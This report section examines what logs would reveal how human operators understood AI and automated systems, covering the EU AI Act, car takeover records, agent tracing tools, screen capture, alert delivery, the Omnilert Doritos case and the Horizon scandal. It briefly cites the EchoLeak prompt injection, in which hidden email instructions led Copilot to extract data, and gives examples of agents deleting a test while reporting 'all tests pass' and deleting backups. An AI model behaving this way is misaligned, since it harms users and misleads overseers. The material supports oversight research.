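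The final text may differ from the draft, and an annex with a sample data structure leaves room for extra fields. VDE lists similar logging topics for EN 18229-1: implementation, the choice of events through risk management, monitoring by providers and deployers, instructions for use, and remote biometric identification. That standard also deals with human oversight, so it may well cover displays. But a rule on how a display should work would not by itself require anyone to keep a copy of what it showed.

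### Cars that ask the driver to take over

Cars fall almost entirely outside these parts of the AI Act, because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle approval laws. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while a person stays in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The regulation does not cover driverless cars like the one in Austin, and the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. But Regulation 157's requirement to log human interventions is more precise than anything in the AI Act.

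Every car with such a system must carry a data storage system for automated driving, separate from the event data recorder that stores speed and braking around a crash. The system has to make an entry when any of the following happens:

- The lane keeping system activates.
- It deactivates, with the reason, which may be the driver's use of the off switch or an override through the steering, brake or accelerator.
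- It issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request that the driver take over, with a reason such as a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver.
- It reduces or suppresses what the driver is doing with the controls.
- It starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or begins to bring the car to a safe stop by itself.
- It detects a collision or a severe failure.

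Each entry records the date and the time to within a second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running. If the log shows a transition demand at 12:00:01 and a steering override at 12:00:07, the driver's response time, from the demand appearing to the driver acting on it, was about six seconds. One-second precision is adequate here because the car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself.

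The entry for suppressed input helps explain the driver's behaviour as well as the car's, because it shows that the driver tried to do something and the car suppressed part of the input. A driver might easily mistake this for a steering fault. The reason "driver unavailable" is also unusual because it is a conclusion about the person, which the car draws from signs such as eye closure, head movement and use of the controls. The regulation requires the car to store the conclusion but not the measurements behind it.

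A driver may press the button when the conditions for automated driving are not met, then take their hands off the wheel, believing the car is steering. This misreading is very dangerous, but the regulation does not require a log entry for it because the system never activated. The recorders on Air France 447 also did not capture failed attempts to engage the autopilot.

The regulation specifies the warnings that accompany a transition demand and requires the car to suspend films and similar distractions on its built-in screens at that moment. However, the required log entry shows only that the system issued the demand. It does not show whether the alert was rendered, meaning that it appeared on the operator's device. The entry would be the same if a dead loudspeaker or a faulty display had failed to deliver the alert.

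### Logs of AI agents

Most coding agents and office assistants are not high-risk systems, so the Act's logging rules do not apply to them. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that these rules govern a high-risk system in operation, but not automatically a development tool used to build another product. The companies that make and use an agent therefore largely decide what its log contains.

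*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes what those companies should keep in case something goes wrong. Its approach to agents comes from human factors methods, which trace an accident from an individual's error back to the organisation around it. It lists four types of "cognitive error": failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. These resemble the steps from noticing to action in the earlier chain, except that the agent makes the mistakes.

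Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three groups of records. Activity logs contain the system and user prompts, outside information such as web pages, the model's reasoning traces, its responses and actions, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software. Documentation covers the system's versions and changes. Tool records describe what each tool allowed the agent to do, what the agent tried to do with it, and what the tool returned. They say developers should store complete inputs and outputs by default and share fuller logs with investigators when an incident merits it.

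Two of these items help explain an operator's mistake: user prompts, which preserve the operator's questions word for word, and the outputs of the surrounding software, which include the results returned to users in chat interfaces. In the case of the deleted test, the log would contain both the deletion and the sentence "all tests pass", so an investigator could tell that the summary was false. The articles of the AI Act do not guarantee a record that would allow this. Even a log with both items would not show whether the sentence was visible when the operator approved the work. It might have been collapsed under a heading or pushed off the screen by later output.

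The case that Ezell and colleagues analyse in detail did not require a record of what the operator understood. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data without any action by the user. The email, the prompts and the agent's reasoning would explain most of it. They also mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and altered it until it no longer worked. The user's expectations matter a great deal in that case, and of the items on their list, only the prompts would help much in establishing what the user expected.

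Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, describe a format that links work done by agents to a signed record of how it was produced. They do not report any use of the format in practice. The session log records prompts, the agent's stated reasoning, tool calls and replies in chronological order. When a developer commits code (saves a finished change to the project's history), the software signs a statement that identifies the sessions behind it. The statement must name an owner, the person accountable for the result, and may also name reviewers.

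In their sample record for a developer working alongside an agent, the owner and the reviewer are the same person, Ada, and the work took just under 20 minutes over three sessions. The fields for human oversight contain only Ada's address. They do not include the time of her review, the files she opened or how much of the change she had on her screen, so the record would be identical whether she had read every line or none. The format has a field for the guidelines the agent received, so an auditor could check whether the company's coding rules were in the agent's input, but not whether Ada had received them. A company could add events to the timeline that record what Ada opened or read. However, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, a valid signature does not show that a statement is complete or true.

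This emphasis is typical of the research. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compares logging methods on ten criteria. Five describe content: the context of the run, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, the agent's explicit reasoning, and its permissions. The other five concern where and how the software captures events. None of the ten is about what a person saw or believed. The permissions criterion covers what the agent was allowed to do, but not what the person who granted the permissions thought they were allowing.

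Wang and colleagues conclude that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence, and this applies well to questions about operators. But they searched for terms such as "agent trajectory" and "agent provenance", which would have missed most research on how people use software, so their review is better evidence of what engineers mean by an agent log than of whether anybody studies operators.

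Commercial logging tools also mostly record what the system did. A trace is the record of one run, divided into timed steps called spans. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, has AI conventions that let a span record the model, the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the tool called. Recording the text of the messages is optional. LangSmith and Langfuse, two widely used tracing products, store questions and answers along with the steps between them. Both also let a developer attach a user's rating to a trace. Ratings don't show whether the user understood the system, because a user who has misread it may still be satisfied with the answer.

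*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) criticises such products because people can alter their records afterwards, and describes an open-source "black-box recorder" that seals each run cryptographically. The recorder intercepts the agent's calls to models and tools, so it stores what the software actually sent. One replay mode returns the recorded results instead of querying the model again, because a second run could produce a different summary. The paper also lists signed two-person approvals and a separate layer of records on human oversight.

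NovaFabric's main limitation in recording the interface is that it intercepts only the calls between the agent and its models and tools. A browser or editor then determines what the operator sees, and NovaFabric doesn't record that. A cockpit recorder that copies the signal before it reaches the display has the same limitation.

### Coverage of the five items

The table compares these sources on five items that would help explain a misreading. "Not listed" means the source has no field or requirement for the item, although a company could still add one.

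| Source | Interface state | Rendered alerts | Operator queries | Interventions | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Only the names of people who verify remote biometric matches | Not listed |
| AESIA, guide to records | Not listed | Alerts generated | Not listed | Users' actions and decisions | Written reasons, in the promotion example |
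| ISO/IEC 24970 draft, as summarised by VDE | Not listed | Notification after an error | Not listed | A trigger for logging | Not listed |
| UN Regulation 157 | Not listed | Transition demands issued | Not listed | Activation, switch-off and overrides, to the second | The car's judgement that the driver is unavailable |
| Ezell and colleagues | Text returned to the user | Not listed | Full prompts | Those that the operator types | Whatever the prompts reveal |
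| Kainan and Hershman | Text of the agent's replies | Not listed | Full prompts | Owner's name, reviewers' optional | Whatever the prompts reveal |
| Wang and colleagues, ten criteria | Not listed | Not listed | Prompts, as inputs | The agent's permissions | Not listed |
| OpenTelemetry, LangSmith and Langfuse | Message text, if captured | Not listed | Message text, if captured | Not listed | Optional user ratings in the two products |
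| Seyedkazemi Ardebili, NovaFabric | Model replies, as sent | Not in the intercepted calls | Prompts, as sent | Signed approvals and oversight records | Not in the intercepted calls |

Every row of the second and third columns lacks the time of display. Where a source covers output or alerts, it records what the system generated, issued or sent. The aviation rule on data link messages does require the time of display where practicable. Without it, an investigator could only estimate the operator's response time from these records.

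The records in the intervention column cover only what operators do, so an operator who watches an agent delete files and lets it continue leaves no entry. The operator may have agreed with the deletion, not been paying attention, or believed the agent was only listing the files. When the system asks for approval, the operator at least has to respond, and the log can hold the response. When the operator only monitors, as Article 14 of the AI Act allows, the log can be the same whether the operator understood the run well or badly misread it.

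## Recording what the screen showed and which alerts reached the operator

An operator who only watches an AI system does little that a log can capture, so the best evidence of what they could have known is often a record of what their device displayed. A software team can record video of the screen, save screenshots at intervals, log every change to the interface and replay the changes, or keep the underlying data and redraw the screen later. Call centres have long recorded their agents' screens, and many websites already log visitors' clicks and scrolling for replay. But most of these methods can produce a clean, plausible picture of something the operator never saw, and investigators need to know how that happens.

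### Screen video

To record a screen, a program on the operator's computer gets a copy of the screen image from the operating system several times a second. It compresses the copies into a video and stores it with timestamps. It can usually capture either the whole screen or a single window.

A video of the whole screen includes any window that covered the AI system's own, but a recording of one window generally does not, because the operating system supplies that window's contents even if something else is in front of it. If the agent in the Austin case had a chat program open over a camera feed, a recording of the feed's window would show the stop arms clearly, although the agent could not see them.

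Whole-screen video makes the fewest assumptions about the software. It works with any program, and it preserves half-loaded pages and misplaced buttons as they appeared. It does have limits:

- Compression can blur small text.
- As with a cockpit recorder's copy, the video looks normal even if the monitor was off.
- A frozen display looks the same as a quiet one.
- Text that the operator had scrolled past or left collapsed does not appear at all.

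### Periodic screenshots

Screenshots work the same way but at longer intervals, and they miss whatever appears and disappears in between. Software that takes a screenshot every ten seconds has a 40 percent chance of catching a pop-up that lasts four seconds. At the 15-second interval of a ship's recorder, the chance falls to about 27 percent.

The software can also take a screenshot whenever something important happens, such as a click on "approve". It has to save the screen as it was before the click, because the approval box may vanish within a fraction of a second. It can do this with a rolling buffer, a recording that overwrites itself after a fixed time unless an event causes the software to keep it. With a 30-second buffer, a click would preserve the 30 seconds before it. The arrival of an alert must also trigger a save, because otherwise the software would keep no recording when an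 operator should have acted but didn't.

### Replaying interface events

Many AI tools run in a web browser, where a page is a tree of elements such as paragraphs, buttons and panels. A replay tool uses that structure instead of pictures:

1. When the page opens, the recorder saves a full copy of the tree, including its styling.
2. It then logs each change with its time, such as new text, an opened panel, a scroll or a resized window.
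3. To replay the session, a player rebuilds the first copy and applies the changes in order.

The result looks like a video, but its text is searchable, so an investigator can search for the word "cancelled" and find the moment when it first appeared. The recording also contains collapsed text if the page had already loaded it.

The recorder captures little outside its own page. A browser reports that a page is hidden when the operator switches to another tab, but it usually still counts the page as visible when another program covers half of it. Replay tools also often leave out video, content embedded from other sites, and graphics that a program draws directly onto a blank area, such as many maps and 3D views. A replay of a remote assistance screen could therefore have empty rectangles where the camera feeds were.

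Small differences in layout can mislead an investigator more than a gap in the recording would. Suppose a panel has room for 30 lines of text, and the operator's computer showed exactly 30, with a warning on the last line. If the player substitutes a slightly wider font, the text may run to 32 lines and push the warning below the edge of the panel. An investigator would then wrongly conclude that the operator had to scroll to read it. To prevent this, the recorder has to save the fonts and styling with the session, because a player that fetches the company's current versions will show old sessions in the new design.

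A lost event can also corrupt everything after it, so recorders should save a fresh copy of the whole page every few minutes. Freezes are harder to deal with. If the page hangs, the recorder inside it usually hangs too, and the gap in the log looks as if the operator was reading quietly. This kind of freeze can be detected if the recorder writes an entry every second, called a heartbeat, even when nothing else happens. A heartbeat does not reveal a fault in which the page keeps updating in memory while the picture on the screen stays still. The replay would then include a warning that never appeared on the operator's screen.

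### Drawing the screen again from stored data

The remaining method needs the least recording on the operator's device. The company keeps every released version of its interface, along with the data it sent to each operator and that operator's settings. After an incident, engineers install the old version, load the data and look at the screen it produces. The French investigators did something similar when they recalculated the flight director on Air France 447.

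The company has to log separately what the operator did with the view, such as scrolling or opening panels. The redrawn screen will also be wrong if the engineers have overlooked anything that affected the original. A label that read "2 minutes ago" may now read "8 months ago". The operator may have been in a trial group with different buttons, or an outside supplier may have since changed the map. An old interface may not run properly in a current browser. These faults may not produce an error message, and the redrawn screen won't show whether the original had frozen or only half loaded.

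Replay and redrawing are easier to trust if the company also keeps some real screenshots to check them against. If 500 randomly chosen screenshots all match the replay, the true mismatch rate is probably below 0.6 percent, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of matching screenshots. But that figure applies to ordinary moments, and incidents tend to happen when a connection is failing or a computer is overloaded, which is also when replays are most likely to go wrong.

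| Method | Another program covered the window | The screen froze | The design has changed since | Collapsed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-screen video | Visible | Looks like a quiet screen | No effect | Missing |
| Whole-screen screenshots | Visible if present at that moment | Look like a quiet screen | No effect | Missing |
| Event replay | Usually missed | May display updates that never appeared | Can move text into or out of view | Included if the page had loaded it |
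| Redrawing from data | Missed | Displays the intended screen | Needs an exact copy of the old version | Included, but not whether it was open |

For a mostly text-based AI tool, the best combination is probably event replay plus a whole-screen screenshot at each approval and alert. The replay supplies the wording and the hidden parts, while the screenshots show when a window was covered and can be used to check the layout. Continuous video makes more sense for remote assistance for cars, because the operator there relies on moving pictures.

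### What is different about AI interfaces

Text from a language model usually arrives a few words at a time. An action log normally holds the finished message, which may be much longer than what the operator had seen when they acted. Suppose a coding agent writes a 240-word explanation at 40 words a second and mentions a permanent deletion at word 200. An operator who clicks "approve" after two seconds has seen at most 80 words, and the warning appears three seconds later. The log therefore needs to record when each piece of text appeared, or at least how much was on the screen when the operator clicked. Some chat products also withdraw an answer partway through when a content filter flags it. The operator may already have read the withdrawn text, so the log should keep it.

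Agents often produce more detail than people want to read, so their interfaces hide some of it. A line such as "Ran 14 commands" may expand into the full list, and a heading such as "Thinking" into the model's reasoning. A log should record whether each of these was open, and for how long. Some companies have another model summarize the reasoning and display that summary instead. An investigator needs both the summary and the original reasoning.

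Similarly, when operators approve a request, they see a description of the action, which may not match the command the software runs. If the request reads "Tidy up old files?" and the command deletes a shared folder, the log should include both, linked by a common identifier. It should also record the description exactly as it was displayed, since a long command may be cut off just before the part that matters.

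Two people supervising the same system may see different things on their screens. Their devices and settings may differ, and the software may adapt its answers to what it has stored about each of them. A screenshot from a colleague's computer is therefore weak evidence of what the operator saw. Some AI products also have the model design a form or chart for a single conversation. That layout is not in any released version of the interface, so engineers can redraw it only if the company saved the code the model wrote.

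### A minimum snapshot

The sample below is an invented record of the moment an operator approved a deletion. A design team could add more fields, but each one here could help distinguish between competing explanations of a mistake.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Time and clock error | 14:03:22.4 on the laptop, whose clock is 0.3 seconds fast |
| Reason for the snapshot | Operator pressed "Approve" |
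| Operator and run | Operator 12, run 88 |
| Device and settings | Laptop, 1280 × 720 pixels, 125% zoom, English, sound off |
| Interface version | Build 5.18, with the "short prompts" trial switched on |
| Text in view | "Delete 'build' and 1 other folder?", and the first 80 words of the explanation |
| Text out of view | Collapsed: the other folder's name, "backups". Not yet displayed: the last 160 words of the explanation |
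| Alerts in view | None |
| Matching action | Entry 5531 in the action log |
| State of the display | Last updated 0.1 seconds earlier. Covered by another program: unknown |

An investigator with only the action log would learn that operator 12 approved the deletion of the backups. The snapshot also shows that the word "backups" was not on the screen at the time, and that the company was trying out shorter prompts. It does not show whether the operator had opened the folder list a minute earlier. The investigator would need the replay or an earlier snapshot to find that out. The last row says "unknown" because, if the recorder can't detect other programs, a blank might lead someone to assume that nothing blocked the operator's view.

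### The stages of an alert

An alert needs a more detailed record than other text because it may have to reach an operator who isn't looking at it. It can fail at several points between the software and the operator, so each stage needs its own timestamp.

| Stage | What can record it | What the timestamp establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | The AI system | The software raised the alert |
| Sent | The alert server, for each recipient | The message left for that person's device |
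| Delivered | The phone network or the device | The device received the message |
| Rendered | The app on the device | The alert appeared on the device |
| In view | The app on the device | The alert was on a lit, unlocked screen and the operator had not scrolled past it |
| Acknowledged | The app, when the operator presses a button | The operator responded, with or without understanding |
| Cancelled | The server, with the name of whoever cancelled | The alert no longer applied |

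Companies most often have the "sent" record, which is easy to overrate because it counts a message even if the recipient's phone had no signal. After the 2022 shooting at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, people disputed whether poor Wi-Fi had hampered the school's alert app. Good Morning America reported that the company behind the app cited its own log, which recorded 91 critical notifications, 68 text messages and 136 emails sent within seconds of the lockdown alert. The investigating committee noted that at least one teacher inside the school had received the alert. So the evidence covers 295 messages sent and at least one received.

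How much a company can record about an alert depends on the channel. For an ordinary text message, the sender can get a delivery receipt at most, because the phone's messaging program doesn't report when it displays the text. If the message contains a link, the sender's server can also log when someone opens the link. A dedicated app can report when it displayed the alert and how long the alert stayed in view, and it can save those times while the phone is offline.

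Cancelling an alert changes its status on the server at once, but the people who received it won't know until a second message reaches them. Like the first, that message has to be sent, delivered, displayed and seen, and it may take a different route. A log that holds only "cancelled, 7:06" records the change on the server but not what anyone's phone showed. This difference was central to an incident at a school in Maryland.

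### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, who was 16, was holding a bag of Doritos while he and three friends waited for a ride outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. The school uses Omnilert, an AI system that searches security camera footage for guns. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), when the software's estimate passes a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it to the school system. The notification can include video, enlarged images and the alert's current status.

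The school system's safety office then either validates the alert and calls the police, or cancels it. Other administrators receive both alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", in the words of Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025). The principal therefore had no formal part in approving alerts. But she received them and could act on them, so a log of what operators understood would have to include her. The school system gave this timeline:

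- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

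Body camera footage shows officers handcuffing and searching the students, according to Focal News' *Students Sue Baltimore County Schools, Police, and AI Vendor* (2026). The officers found no gun.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. The details here come from an account of the findings in The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal viewed it in a text message, opened the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told them that before she noticed the cancellation, she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who said they had cleared the school grounds.

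The inspector general found only that this could happen with the phone. The evidence that it did happen is the principal's own account, given after the incident had become a public controversy.

The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. No court has yet tested their allegations. According to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn* (2026), they allege that the principal "never acknowledged the Alert's cancelation" or checked whether the alert was still active. They say that more than ten minutes after the cancellation, she sent the resource officer a screenshot of Allen holding the bag. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, adds an allegation that the system sent a second text announcing the cancellation.

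One of the students' lawyers told Focal News that the principal had video and photographs "and still overrides the cancellation". She could have overridden the cancellation only if she knew about it, so his claim conflicts with the account she gave the inspector general. The allegation that she never acknowledged the cancellation is compatible with either version, because it may mean that she ignored the message, never saw it, or simply did not press a button.

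### Which records would separate the explanations

The principal acted as if the alert were still active. If she believed it was, she misread its status, which is a separate mistake from thinking that the bag might be a gun. The table shows what the stage records for the cancellation message would contain under each explanation, beside the evidence made public so far.

| Explanation | Stage records for the cancellation on the principal's phone | Public evidence |
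|---|---|---|
| It never arrived, or arrived too late | Sent by about 7:06, with no delivery before 7:17 | She noticed it eventually, so it probably arrived. No delivery time is public |
| It arrived and she did not see it | Delivered before 7:17, but not in view before then | Her own account, and the finding that zooming in could hide the message |
| She saw it and misunderstood it | In view before 7:17, followed by her report to the officer | None published |
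| She saw it and overruled it | The same as for a misunderstanding | The lawyer's description |

The public record shows that the safety office cancelled the alert by 7:06, and the inspector general's account supports the claim that a cancellation text went out. The record doesn't show when the text reached the principal's phone or whether it appeared on her screen before 7:17. The best-supported explanation is that the text arrived and she overlooked it, but most of the same evidence would also fit if poor reception delayed the text until 7:20.

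The time the principal first opened the link is missing, and it would be especially informative. If she opened it at 7:05, the page loaded before the cancellation, and the cancellation text arrived while she was watching or enlarging the video. The text would have been easy to miss, and the page may have kept displaying an active alert. If she opened the link at 7:16, the cancellation had probably been on her phone for ten minutes. The page would have loaded after the status changed, so the investigators would need to know whether it displayed the word "cancelled", and where. Bot Mutiny says she opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, but Raw Story, which quotes the complaint directly, gives that timing only for the screenshot. Omnilert's server may well have logged exactly when she opened the link, since web servers normally record this.

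The published timelines also differ slightly. The students' lawyers put the alert at about 7:05 and say that six police cars had surrounded the students by 7:21, but the school system says the first officer arrived at 7:23. A two-minute discrepancy makes little difference to an eleven-minute gap, but it would matter if the principal had opened the link within a minute of the cancellation.

The students' lawyers also said in a press release, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026), that the alert "kept going" after reviewers had recognised the mistake. They may mean only that people went on passing it along. The "sent" records could show whether the system itself sent further notices after 7:06. If it did, the principal had a much better reason to think that the alert was active.

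Stage records could not show whether she misunderstood the cancellation or deliberately overruled it, because in both cases the message was in view and she reported the alert anyway. The wording of the cancellation would help. A text that read "Alert cancelled" without naming the school or the time could seem to refer to something else, particularly in a system that has sent staff thousands of alerts. Her training matters too. The Banner reported that investigators were told administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify it because nobody produced attendance logs. An investigator would also need her own words from the time, such as the message she sent with the screenshot.

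The inspector general recommended that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone would view alerts in the same format. Unlike a text message, the app can record when it displayed a cancellation, so it could also supply the missing stages. It could show the cancellation across the enlarged image, where someone studying the student's hand would be looking.

None of that would have reached the police with the alert. A screenshot keeps showing the alert's original status however many times the server changes it. According to the lawsuit, as summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), ten people in the police department had received the notification and a police facilitator had helped to cancel it, but the officers sent to the school had not seen the cancellation. In *Omnilert*, a campaign page about the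 case from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students' lawyers recommend that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. Whoever forwards an alert would have to include its identifier, because dispatchers can't look up its status from a picture and a description alone.

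## Recording what operators asked, approved and changed

A copy of the screen shows what an operator could have known at a given moment. The operator's next actions are evidence of how they understood it, but some actions are much better evidence than others. A typed question may state a belief explicitly, whereas a click on "approve" looks the same whether the operator understood the request or never read it.

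### Questions

An operator's question can reveal what they don't know, as "is it still running?" does, or what they take for granted. "When will you finish copying the files?" assumes that the agent is copying them. If the agent is actually moving them, so that the originals disappear, the question is evidence that the operator misunderstood the task. People seldom state such assumptions deliberately, so the log needs to include their exact words. A summary such as "asked about progress" would omit the word "copying", which shows the misunderstanding.

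The log also needs to include the answer as the operator saw it. If the agent replied "about two minutes" without correcting the operator's word "copying", the operator had some reason to think the word was right.

To test a system, operators sometimes ask it questions they already know the answers to, and a worried operator may ask mainly to have the question on record. The absence of a question is even harder to interpret, because an operator who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. The worst misreadings may therefore leave no questions in the log.

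### Approvals

An approval shows that someone accepted a request. Their understanding of that request depends on its wording, any details hidden from view, and its scope. Many coding agents let the user allow a command once or always, and someone who clicks "always allow" may think the permission ends with the current task. The log should therefore record both the scope described on the button and the scope the software applied.

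Approvals are also very common. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before every action. gu-log (2026), summarising a post by Anthropic's engineers, reports that users approve 93 percent of requests. It describes these approvals as instant and calls the arrangement "security theater". Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives the same number only as an approval rate, which doesn't measure how quickly users approved.

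An approval rate doesn't measure how carefully users review requests. Suppose two users each receive 100 requests, one of which would delete a database. The first user refuses the deletion and six harmless requests, while the second approves the deletion and refuses seven harmless requests. Both have an approval rate of 93 percent, and they can be distinguished only with a log that links each click to its request.

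Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users check fewer steps and watch for trouble instead.

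That is plausible, though people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Also, if an agent never pauses for permission, a user who wants to object has to interrupt it. Either way, a large share of session logs will contain no approval clicks, so the investigator will have to rely on questions and interventions.

### Corrections, stops and takeovers

A correction usually reveals more than an approval because it shows what the operator wanted changed. If an operator changes a payment from £4,100 to £1,400, they evidently thought the first figure was wrong. Unnecessary interventions are particularly useful to an investigator. An operator who restarts an agent that was only waiting for a test to finish probably thought the agent had crashed.

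Stops are more ambiguous. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by motive:

- In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction.
- In 17 percent, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.
- In 7 percent, the user had received enough help to go on alone.
- In another 7 percent, the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing the result.
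- In 5 percent, the user had changed the requirements.

So a stop by itself is weak evidence that the operator thought the agent was making a mistake. Operators often explain the stop in the first words they type afterwards. These motives are inferences from logs, and Anthropic could not check the conversations by hand because of its privacy rules.

When an operator takes over from the system, the log should include what the system was about to do, because the operator may have been reacting to what they expected it to do. A driver who grabs the wheel just before the car would have braked may have believed that it had not detected the obstacle. A record of the planned braking would be some evidence of that belief, which the car's speed and position would not reveal.

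### Who performed the act

All of this assumes that the person named in the log did what the log attributes to them. The British Post Office's Horizon system is the best-known example of how unsafe that assumption can be. Horizon was accounting software for local branches, supplied by Fujitsu, and not an AI system. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran those branches responsible for the shortfalls that Horizon reported, and prosecuted many of them.

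The High Court judge Peter Fraser (2019) found in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that defects in the Horizon system could cause apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, as the Court of Appeal later noted in *R Post Office Limited v White* (2022). In April 2021, the Court of Appeal (2021) quashed the convictions of 39 former subpostmasters.

Horizon's own actions could appear under a subpostmaster's user ID. In October 2012, at the Lepton branch in West Yorkshire, Horizon automatically reversed a customer's bill payment while recovering from a failed connection. The data that the Post Office normally consulted showed the reversal under the subpostmaster's ID. He denied making it, and Fujitsu's more detailed records confirmed his account. An investigator who relied on the first set of data and asked why he had reversed the payment would have been trying to find out what he believed when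 he did something he had not done.

Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* describes how a Fujitsu support team could also change branch accounts remotely and hide the changes from subpostmasters. The parties to the litigation disagreed about what to call these changes. The expert witness Jason Coyne used "balancing transaction" for entries that support staff could insert by several routes. A commentary on his evidence, in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Alan Bates and others v Post Office Limited Coyne 2 Report*, objected that the term applied only to entries made with one particular tool. A count based on that narrower definition would have missed changes that staff made in other ways. A log can avoid this sort of dispute by recording the route staff used for each change.

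The records that reach a court may also be incomplete. At the Apex Corner branch in London, the subpostmaster reported 13 missing transactions in March 2008. Gerald Barnes, a Fujitsu developer, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that a technical problem had left transactions "marooned" on the branch's counter, without copies on the central servers. He thought the transactions would have looked normal to the subpostmaster, but stressed that this was not his technical area. According to The Independent, the 13 transactions did not appear in the audit data because someone had inserted them back into the system remotely.

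Fujitsu supplied that incomplete data in 2023 for the former subpostmaster's appeal. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry heard that people found the gap when they compared the data with a report on Giro cheques, dated 10 April 2008, that the subpostmaster had produced for the appeal. This is a good argument for giving operators their own copy of the record, because someone with only the company's copy has little to compare it with.

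AI agents make the attribution problem more common. A coding agent often works through the developer's login, so the file server and the project's history show the developer's name beside everything the agent does. An agent that operates a web browser may click "approve" itself, and a recorder inside the page could mistake the click for a person's. Claude Code's newer "auto mode" hands many approvals to a second AI model, as gu-log explains. A log that records only "approved" would not show whether a person had seen the request.

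The simplest safeguard is to give the agent its own account and record the person it is working for in a separate field. The log should also show whether approval came from a click on one request, a click on a batch, a standing rule the operator set earlier, or another model. An investigator who finds that a deletion was approved under a standing rule can then check when the operator created the rule and ask what they understood it to cover.

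### Fields and a sample record

| Act | Fields to store | What they may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every act | Time, account, what started it (person, agent, rule or support staff), route, screen snapshot | Whether a person acted, and what they could see |
| Question | Exact words, answer as displayed, next act | What the operator did not know or took for granted |
| Approval or refusal | Request as displayed, command behind it, details opened, scope offered and applied, time the request appeared, batch size | What the operator accepted, and whether they had time to read it |
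| Correction | Values before and after, any explanation, whether the system kept the change | What the operator thought was wrong |
| Stop or takeover | Control used, what the system was doing and about to do, whether it complied, first words afterwards | What the operator expected to happen |

A stop button press and its effect need separate log entries, as in aviation's three-part button record, because the button can fail and leave the system running.

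The invented record below continues the earlier example in which operator 12 approved the deletion of a folder called "backups".

| Time | Act | Started by | Content | Further fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:31.0 | Question | Operator 12, keyboard | "will clearing build break anything?" | Answer displayed: "No, I can recreate it." |
| 14:03:20.4 | Request displayed | Agent, run 88 | "Delete 'build' and 1 other folder?" | The command names "build" and "backups" |
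| 14:03:22.4 | Approval | Operator 12, mouse | This request only | Response time 2.0 seconds, folder list never opened |
| 14:03:22.9 | Deletion | Agent, using operator 12's account | Both folders | Entry 5531 in the action log |
| 14:03:50.2 | Stop | Operator 12, keyboard | Escape key | Agent was running tests and stopped in 0.4 seconds |
| 14:03:58.7 | Question | Operator 12, keyboard | "where did backups go?" | Answer displayed: "I deleted it with your approval." |

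The operator's first question was only about "build", the last one suggests surprise, and the folder list was never opened. The operator therefore probably approved the request without knowing that it included the backups. They may have known, regretted the decision and feigned surprise, but that is less likely so soon after the deletion and before anyone else had noticed it. Without the third column, operator 12 would appear to have done the deletion by hand.

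### Response time as evidence

Response time is cheap to collect, since the software only has to store two times, and easy to over-interpret.

Hospitals have the best data. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, analysed 1.2 million pop-up alerts that clinicians at Duke University's hospitals and clinics received over 17 months. They measured how long each alert stayed open, and excluded those open for more than ten minutes because the clinician might have gone to do something else. Clinicians closed 67 percent of inpatient alerts in under three seconds, and 26 percent in under two. They closed 39 percent of outpatient alerts in under three seconds.

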